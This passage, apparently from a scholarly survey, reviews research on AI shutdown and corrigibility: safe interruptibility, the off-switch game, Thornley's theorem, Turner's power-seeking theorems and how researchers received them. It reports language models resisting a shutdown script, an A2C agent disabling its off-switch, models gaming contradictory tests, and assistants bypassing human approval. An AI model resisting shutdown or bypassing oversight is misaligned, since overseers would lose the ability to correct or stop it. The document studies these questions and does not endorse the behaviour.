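- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes next).

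Here r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, stepping outside gives no reward, and once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and going back in is worth 0. Q-learning always uses the value of the better action, so it values stepping outside at 0.9, even if interruptions force the robot back in half the time. Sarsa uses the actions the robot actually takes, including the forced ones, so its estimate settles at about 0.45. Because sorting boxes is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

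Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa is not. They then made Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change. After an interruption, the new version calculates its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

The proofs need strong conditions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes, and it must try every action in every state infinitely often. If the button always worked, the agent might never learn what happens beyond the point where people stop it. The button therefore has to fail some of the time at first and become more reliable as the agent learns, which is a drawback in an emergency switch. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a button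 because N might be wrong.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" devoted one paragraph of its introduction to the fear that a "superintelligent" agent would resist shutdown. As a counterexample, the paper proved a version of its result for an ideal agent that learns to do well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but the proof showed that an agent can be very good at learning and planning without resisting shutdown, provided its designers can keep interruptions out of what it learns. The paper mentioned harm to the agent or its environment but did not discuss extinction.

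The paper appeared at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established machine learning conference. Newspapers wrote about Google's "big red button", although building a button was never the hard part. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) described the work as a new approach to corrigibility.

Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether their approach would work for policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without first building a table of values. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they now mostly use descendants of those methods. In DeepMind's gridworlds, A2C, which belongs to the same family, learned to disable the off-switch, while Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, did not. That is only one small test, but it gives no reason to assume the theorem extends to language models.

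### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent does not mind being switched off, but it has no reason to keep its switch working. A Berkeley group that included Russell tried to give agents such a reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U could be positive or negative, and it has three options.

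- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth E[U] on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off.

A rational human who knows U will let the robot proceed if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative. Waiting therefore produces the larger of U and 0 in every case, and its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than either E[U] or 0:

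E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. The robot keeps its off-switch because the human's choice gives it useful information.

Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. It thinks the action is probably good, but sees about a 31 per cent chance that it is harmful. Acting at once is worth 1. The value of waiting is

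1 × Φ(0.5) + 2 × φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69 + 0.70 ≈ 1.40

where Φ is the standard normal distribution's cumulative probability and φ is its density. The robot gains about 0.40 by letting the human decide.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p. A wrong choice blocks good actions and permits bad ones, so it is worth E[min(U, 0)], or about −0.40. Waiting is then worth 1.40(1 − p) − 0.40p, or about 1.40 − 1.79p. This falls below 1 when p is greater than about 0.22, so the robot does better by bypassing the human.

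Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they showed that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers more readily when it is uncertain and the human's decision depends on how good the action really is. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off-switch.

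The robot also has less reason to defer as it learns. If the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5, waiting gains only about 0.004, and a human who errs more than about 0.4 per cent of the time is no longer worth consulting. Designers could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also pointed out that their robot can get information only from the human. A robot that could learn about U in some other way might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

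Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty as a general solution. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent would be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and would study the question. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would have no doubt that inner satisfaction was the right goal. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's designers have correctly described how people's choices reveal what they want, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a mistaken description to future work.

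Their paper appeared in 2017 at IJCAI, one of the main general AI conferences. They opened it with Alan Turing's 1951 remark about turning off the power "at strategic moments". They suggested that the human and the robot could, at the extreme, stand for the human race and all AI systems together, but they did not mention extinction.

The robot in the game also differs from a typical language model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that if an agent in an ordinary MDP cannot learn more about its rewards, it can replace its uncertainty about them with a single average and behave exactly the same. Training on human feedback usually gives a language model a single score of this kind to raise, and nothing in that training makes the model treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that the score was wrong.

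### Dropping the assumptions

Wängberg and colleagues thought the original off-switch game's assumptions about beliefs and human error were unrealistic. Their paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), gives a method for finding the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of error. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave considered what happens if asking the human reduces utility. In the example with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, a robot would stop asking even a perfectly rational human if each question reduced utility by more than 0.40.

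The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which is least likely to be true of the powerful systems people worry about. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side some information that the other lacks. In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the available code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

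| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is 2, so the person agrees. The average payoff of always waiting is therefore 1.

The person and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks permission only when the code is modern. The person then knows that a request means modern code, and agrees only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So even when the assistant shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational, the best strategy sometimes has the assistant act without giving the person a chance to switch it off.

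Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the person can see only the first digit, but if the person can see the whole number, the best strategy is for the assistant to act on its own for one of the two types of code. Garber and colleagues found that the assistant could also defer less when it knew less or could send a few more messages. But if it could report everything it had seen, there would always be a best strategy in which it deferred.

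In all these games, the assistant bypasses the person because that gives the person a better outcome on average. This finding is worrying mainly because it removes a reason to expect helpful systems to defer. The person can't tell from outside whether an assistant is right to act alone or has misjudged the payoffs, and has lost the chance to check.

The philosopher Sven Neth made a more basic objection in "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). The off-switch theorem relies on the principle that free information never makes a decision worse. This holds for agents that maximise expected utility and update their beliefs in the standard way, but an agent with a different attitude to risk may prefer not to learn. Neth also argued that even an agent that values learning might not expect the human's choice to reveal the human's real preferences.

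Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in 2025 to make deference an objective in its own right. His agent has five separate objectives, weighted so that deference and keeping the off-switch available come before everything else, including its task. He proved that such an agent defers in the partially observed game, and that in longer problems the chance of a violation stays small if the agent has learned each objective accurately enough. The proof no longer depends on the agent finding the human's judgment useful. But somebody would have to train a system to measure deference correctly in unfamiliar situations. This is close to the problem Soares and colleagues had with lists of penalties, which they expected a clever agent to find ways around. Nayebi also proved that no general method can determine whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever stop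 being corrigible.

### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley brought the problem back to philosophy with a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, written partly to interest decision theorists. His agent can try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to have it pressed. Suppose the probability of a press is 10, 50 and 90 per cent respectively, and the agent values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 4. Trying to prevent a press then has an expected value of 9.4, leaving the button alone 7, and trying to cause a press 4.6. If the agent valued shutdown more than carrying on, the order would reverse.

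Thornley proved this without assuming that the agent's preferences have numerical values. He assumed six conditions, most of them familiar from decision theory. One is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most disputed is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers one outcome to the other will reliably try to bring it about.

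In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the proof but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe. He compares the agent to his dog, which would prefer to eat disgusting things off the pavement but drops them when asked. If people urgently ask an agent to shut down, it learns that carrying on may be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to defying a request, even if it would otherwise be indifferent to tampering with a button.

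Thorstad acknowledges that this would not help with an agent that cared little about what people want, but he says that anyone who expects such agents has to argue for them separately. He seems right about the theorem, but Bostrom did argue for such agents separately, from the premise that most stated goals omit things people value. The dispute is therefore again about that premise.

Thornley tried to avoid the problem by dropping the assumption that the agent must prefer one outcome to the other. An agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length has no reason to resist shutdown. He and several colleagues trained small agents to have such preferences. The agents collected coins in a gridworld where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They learned to choose almost at random between a short life and a long one, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever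 they chose.

Thorstad objects that the agent also has no reason to choose a longer life when people would benefit. Suppose a short life yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100. The agent still picks the short life half the time, so it averages 50.5 coins instead of 100. Thornley's group recognised that, for this reason, their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. The loss may be worth accepting if capable systems would otherwise resist shutdown, but the theorem can't show how many of them would.

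### Thirteen language models and a shutdown script

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested whether existing systems resist being shut down. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

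The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. All have since been superseded. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to shut down even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

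Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the instructions were unclear. When they told three leading models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had a strong desire to survive, that reason should have made them resist more.

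Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, that most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from a single model, and that nobody would have been harmed if the models had kept going. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

The original instructions told the models to finish a task, and a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish is doing roughly what Omohundro predicted his chess robot would do. He never claimed that the robot would need a survival instinct. But his argument implied that such a machine would be hard to persuade to accept shutdown, and most of these models stopped avoiding it when the instructions to do so were clear enough.

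## Theorems on power-seeking

Neither Bostrom nor the off-switch papers specified how many goals would give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an early theorem about instrumental convergence for an agent that moves resources around a world divided into regions, but the theorem depended on special rules for how the regions change.

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, wanted a result that held in many worlds and for almost any goal. He and four colleagues released a first version of their paper in December 2019. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presented the finished theorems at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Turner and his colleagues hoped to clarify a public argument about whether machines would seek power. Critics, including the machine learning pioneer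 Yann LeCun, had said that people who expected this were projecting human instincts onto machines.

### What counts as power

Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They began with an MDP that has no rewards. A goal is then a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted total that an agent with goal R could expect to collect from state s onwards if it followed the best possible policy. (A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.) A state is powerful if its optimal value is high on average over many reward functions:

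POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

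Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. One shuts it down, a state it can never leave. The other takes it to a junction, from which it can go to A, B or C and stay there forever. The rewards are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. (The agent can get a reward while shut down because the reward only measures how well an outcome fits its goal.) At the junction, the agent can choose the best of three rewards. The largest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the junction has a power of 3/4.

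The measure also depends on timing. A room in which the agent can stay in either of two places has a power of 2/3. If the agent can stay in one place but can visit the other only every second step, the room's power falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues preferred this measure to empowerment, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had considered, partly because using empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look.

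### Why most reward functions favour the larger branch

An agent that does not discount the future cares only about its long-run average reward, so only where it ends up matters. Shutdown is then best only when it has the highest of the four rewards, which happens with probability 1/4. With discounting, the reward at the junction matters too, and shutdown is best with probability 1/2 − γ/4. This probability is 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next step and falls toward 1/4 as the agent becomes more patient.

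The main result does not depend on the uniform distribution, although these numbers do. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to shutdown, A, B and C in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and the junction leads to the 10 in the other 18.

The general proof pairs up reward functions.

1. Take any reward function that makes shutdown strictly better than A, B and C.
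2. Swap the rewards of shutdown and A. Now A has the highest reward, so the agent should go to the junction.
3. Making the same swap again restores the original, so two different reward functions can never turn into the same one. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours the junction.

At least as many arrangements of the rewards must therefore favour the junction as favour shutdown. In this example, shutdown's reward could also be swapped with B's or C's, so the ratio is three to one. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action when, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

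For more complicated worlds, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how often it visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these visits by the states' rewards and adding up the results gives the policy's value. If relabelling some states turns everything the agent can do on one branch into things it can do on a larger one, the swapping argument applies again, and optimal policies tend to take the larger branch. With discounting, the match has to be exact at every step. The stop at the junction prevents an exact match in the example above, so only the theorem for agents that do not discount applies there. They acknowledged that exact matches are hard to find. Without discounting, only the agent's long-run behaviour has to match, so the argument covers many more environments.

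Their result on shutdown follows from this. An agent that does not discount future reward will tend not to settle permanently in any one state if it could settle in others. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, and the final screen never changes. A player that stays alive can reach thousands of other cycles of states and repeat them forever. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them differ greatly from Pac-Man's real scoring.

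The result is less specific to shutdown than it sounds. If the agent could settle in any of a thousand places, shutdown would be best for about one in a thousand arrangements of rewards, and so would any other place. Shutdown differs in practice because a robot can pass through the middle of a room on its way somewhere else but cannot pass through being shut down. Operators also have a particular interest in shutdown, but the proof doesn't depend on this.

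The definition of power does not imply that an optimal agent goes where it has more power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet with uniform rewards the action leading to 3/4 is best only a third of the time. This can happen because power is an average, so an action can lead to more of it by being much better for a few goals and slightly worse for the rest.

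### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about the best possible policy, which a real agent may never find. An appendix to the paper gives the example of a lottery, where some policy would have you buy the winning ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win. Suppose one door leads to two easily reached outcomes, and another leads to three, two of which require the agent to guess one exact action out of an astronomical number. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, a perfect agent has a power of 2/3 behind the first door and 3/4 behind the second. An agent that will never guess the rare actions has only 1/2 behind the second door, so on average it does better to choose the first.

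Turner and colleagues also assumed a finite MDP in which the agent sees the full state and the best policy takes the rules into account. In most real tasks, the agent sees only part of the state. They expected their conclusions to carry over to more realistic agents but left the proof to later work.

Counting every arrangement of rewards equally is a larger assumption, because developers do not choose rewards at random. A developer who wants a robot to stop at closing time can give stopping a high reward, no matter how many arrangements would favour something else. Turner and colleagues recognised this and replied that it might still be hard to find a reward function that did not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their reply is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem.

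The theorem also does not show that a powerful agent would take anything from people. It considers only a single agent's power, and Turner and colleagues said they did not yet understand when seeking power would disempower others. But they conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". In their conclusion, they wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

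Turner (2022) was less cautious in the abstract of his doctoral thesis. He wrote that his theorems suggested an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most possible goals conflict with ours. That conclusion requires an argument that real agents resemble optimal ones and a reason to treat their goals as typical of all possible goals.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and his colleague Prasad Tadepalli dealt with the assumption of optimality first. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), they noticed that the swapping argument does not need the agent to choose the best outcome. It only needs the agent's choice to be redirectable by changing its goal. They called such a decision-maker retargetable.

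One example is a rule that receives a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Replacing 1 with any other number changes the choice from A to B, so five of the six numbers lead to B. A rule that always picks A is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Many kinds of agent are retargetable in this sense, including some that do not maximize reward. An agent that picks at random from the two best outcomes, a simple version of Taylor's quantilizer, chooses shutdown at the fork 1 time in 4. So does an agent that tries to get the lowest reward, and so does one that picks at random from all the outcomes.

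This makes the theorem much more general, but it also shows how little we can infer from it about an agent's motives. The agent with its eyes shut usually ends up on the branch with more outcomes just because that branch has more of them. This fits the technical definition of "power-seeking", but Bostrom was worried about an agent that would work out that people might switch it off and would act to stop them. The theorem covers that agent only because it, too, is retargetable.

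Developers might instead look for a training method that resembles the rule that always picks A. If a method produced agents that accepted shutdown whatever else the developer rewarded, it would not be retargetable away from shutdown. Corrigibility researchers had been working on whether anyone can build such a method, and counting outcomes does not make that problem easier or harder.

### Agents that come out of training

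In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the results would still hold once agents were trained. They wanted to show that trained agents were likely to have power-seeking incentives, and that knowing this would help people predict bad behaviour in new situations.

Their argument relies on the fact that training data cannot fully determine a goal. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a certain reward function, and the agent never encounters shutdown or another state, D, during training. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and D would not change the rewards the agent received, so both versions of the goal fit the data equally well. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or go to D.

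Krakovna and Kramar treat shutdown as a state that the agent visits once, whereas it can return to D repeatedly. (In the 2021 model, a shut-down agent went on collecting the same reward for ever.) Suppose that all rewards are positive and that the agent would reach D in three steps and then stay. If γ is 0.9, going to D is worth 7.29 times the reward there. A goal then favours shutdown only if its reward for shutdown is more than 7.29 times its reward for D. After the swap, such a goal strongly favours D, so every goal that favours shutdown has a partner that avoids it. If γ is 0.5, going to D is worth only a quarter of the reward there, and the agent may still prefer to shut down after the swap. The result therefore requires agents that care enough about the future.

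Considering only goals that fit the training data, instead of all possible goals, partly answers the objection that developers choose rewards on purpose, because developers can only choose rewards for situations they think of. But the proof assumes that training produces a policy that is optimal on the training data. It also shows how many goals fit, but not which of them a neural network would learn, and networks may generalise in some ways much more readily than in others. Developers can also include shutdown in training so that its reward is no longer arbitrary.

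Ngo and colleagues tried to connect power-seeking to training without counting goals. They argued that if an agent with a harmful goal behaved well until training was over, its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goal behind it. If so, training could strengthen a dangerous goal that began as one possibility among many. However, the argument is informal, and it assumes, without support from the theorems, that the agent has such a goal and understands its situation before this reinforcement starts.

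### Turner's second thoughts

Before Turner published the final paper, another researcher told him in an online discussion that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies. The researcher argued that the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complicated, and that studying it might tell people very little about systems that learn. Turner disagreed and compared his work to physicists starting with a spherical cow. He later added a note to the discussion saying that his critic had been right and that not listening was "a serious error" that had made his work much less useful.

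Turner's main regret was that the 2021 paper treated reward as the thing a trained agent tries to get. Reward is a signal that changes a network's weights during training. The trained network may pursue something else, as the agent that collected useless keys did, or nothing at all. Turner said the first paper made this mistake "super strongly" and the 2022 paper less so. He added warnings to the first paper, and said that whenever he imagined publicising the second, he felt it would "just make it worse", because he had come to think that the usual worries about utility maximisers were subtly misguided.

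He was still proud of the first paper within its scope, and thought the second might apply to realistic agents. He now saw the theorems as informative about agents that plan by consulting an internal measure of what they want, and a given neural network may or may not work that way. By September 2024 he also said he was less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment.

NeurIPS accepted both of his papers on the subject, which was more than earlier writers on instrumental convergence had achieved at a machine learning conference. Acceptance is good evidence that the reviewers found the definitions reasonable and the results worth publishing, but not that they believed in a coming catastrophe. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" offers its remark about taking resources from others only as a conjecture, and states explicitly that it proves nothing about superintelligent agents. People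 who know only the title can easily miss this, because "optimal", "tend" and "power" all have narrower technical meanings in the paper than in ordinary use.

### Does counting tell us anything?

Philosophers have mostly accepted the proofs and disputed what follows from them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, and that it is not enough for power to be useful to them. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An agent that wanted above all to save the whales would also seek power in Turner's sense.

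He also shows how much the result depends on how one draws the MDP. He replaces the single shutdown state with a region called Dreamland, which contains many harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, and A, B and C are still the alternatives, then with uniform rewards and no discounting the best outcome lies in Dreamland 9 times out of 12. The theorem that seemed to show that agents would avoid shutdown now implies that they would usually enter Dreamland.

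Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem face an awkward choice. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy solution. If agents would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original argument loses its force too. The second is surely true of most agents. A defender could say that the outcomes available to a running agent differ in ways that matter to many goals, while ways of being switched off do not. This seems reasonable, but the swapping argument was supposed to work without any claim about which differences agents will care about.

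His last objection is that rearranging an agent's values does not tell us how easily it could have had different ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rob her, but that doesn't mean he was lucky not to become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of arrangements that would make him do wrong, without making him any more likely to have one of them.

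This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability. His reasons for expecting better values from AI are weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the question, but the models that passed ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests also had clear instructions and often acted against them to get a better score. Asking models what they would do cannot settle how well training instils values, and neither can the theorems.

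In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the argument about random goals more fairly by supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asking what decision theory then predicts. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping the same desires and towards keeping options open. He does not think these amount to a tendency to seek power over people. Getting rid of humanity could even close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

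In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without trying to preserve its goals, which Bostrom had thought almost any agent would do. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's case for danger from AI depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that two leading accounts of promotion do not support it.

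### When power predicts behaviour

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the most careful defence of the basic idea, in response to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). It uses decision trees with a finite number of final outcomes, rather than an MDP with rewards at every step, and lets the agent value those outcomes in any way. From any point in the tree, the agent can bring about certain lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power when it has a wider choice of lotteries.

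His "random agent" maximises expected utility. Its utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. He then compares four ways position X could give more power than position Y.

| What X offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery available at Y, and more | It is more likely to choose X than Y |
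| Y's lotteries, extended in every direction | It is almost certain to choose X |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and more | It is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, extended in every direction | It is more likely to choose X than Y |

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney admits that the first two results are elementary but thinks they have interesting consequences. For instance, if X extends Y's lotteries in every direction, an agent will accept at least some small risk of a bad outcome to get to X. With a little idealisation, the results also cover survival, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened if it had died, but can also do other things.

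Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so these comparisons are often inconclusive. Tarsney proved that this is unavoidable. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. At X the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each. At Y it can raise the chance of any one of them to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers X, because at Y the outcome it hates would still have a 1/6 chance. An agent that cares only about getting one particular outcome prefers Y, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position a random agent would be more likely to choose depends on how common each sort of agent is. No measure of power can therefore rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

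The exception is an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no other position is better, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt had serious downsides. In a world where many agents keep each other in check, as people do now, seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. The theorems predict much less in such a world.

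Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether gaining power must mean taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so obliging that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. He also allows that an agent might dislike seeking power. But he thinks even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would be inclined to seek power is enough to worry about. How much to worry then depends largely on whether any AI system will get so far ahead that it could gain nearly absolute power, which is the part of Bostrom's argument that the theorems do not address.

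## Evidence on whether machine learning researchers were persuaded

Someone can work on reward hacking, or accept a theorem about power-seeking, without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. Most of the people who recast AI risk as machine learning problems wanted researchers to take up the topics, and many also wanted them to share the worry. There is fairly good evidence that researchers took up the topics, but less that they accepted the argument about catastrophe. It is hard to show that the recasting caused either change.

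### The reception of "Concrete Problems"

Some of the earliest praise came from people who already agreed with the authors. Holden Karnofsky recommended the paper by Amodei and colleagues on Open Philanthropy's website within days of its release. He said it would give readers a sense of how tractable the risks were, and of the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He also disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation. His enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of how the paper struck unconvinced researchers, but it shows that a funder now had examples of projects it could pay for.

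Later researchers adopted the paper's five problems as a description of the field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the earlier paper with turning the fears of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. They wanted to measure how much AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased software. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out the relevant ones. They consulted surveys organised around the five problems to choose the safety keywords.

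A keyword search found 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms, just under 3 per cent of the total, and another 609 that matched both safety and ethics terms. Hardly any such papers existed in 2014, so the number has grown substantially, although Hendrycks had hoped for more than a third of the machine learning community. Keywords can't show why somebody wrote a paper. A paper on reward hacking counts as safety research even if its author only wanted a more reliable coding assistant.

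### What researchers thought of the arguments

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Gates asked what they thought of two parts of Bostrom's argument: that highly intelligent systems would not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that they would have a reason to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent of AI alignment.

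Gates also asked some of them whether they might work on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. Almost all of these 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who were not interested wanted to see examples of the risks in existing systems. These answers fit what those who recast AI risk as machine learning problems had assumed about their audience, but they also suggest that six years of that work had not yet reached many of the people it was meant for.

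Five or six months later, 51 per cent of the interviewees said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. Still, these effects are larger than any found from giving researchers something to read.

Gates then tried reading material. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns (2022) describe a pilot study of about 28 randomly selected authors from three machine learning conferences. Each person read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings gave roughly this order, from most to least preferred:

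1. Steinhardt's blog series on why future systems will be different
2. Gates's talk about the interviews
3. An essay by Sam Bowman on why language researchers should engage with safety
4. Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment
5. Russell's 2014 reply to the Edge discussion
6. Christiano's talk on current alignment research
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning
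8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written by and for machine learning researchers. In their written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and the emphasis on existential risk. The last three items on the list were popular among effective altruists, so the people trying to persuade researchers had not been good at guessing what would appeal to them.

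The exact ranking is not very reliable, because everyone received the texts in the same order and knew who had written them. When people rated how much they liked each text, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, and one reader calculated that chance could easily account for the gap.

A larger problem is that people can like a text without changing their minds. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt's series contains little about existential risk, and may have come first because it gave readers less to disagree with. One guessed that a typical reader would go on with their career unaffected. Gates agreed that the texts differed in content as well as presentation, and had no data on what researchers thought afterwards. Avoiding existential risk can't fully explain the ranking, though, because Gates's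 own talk, which came second, was about alignment and existential risk.

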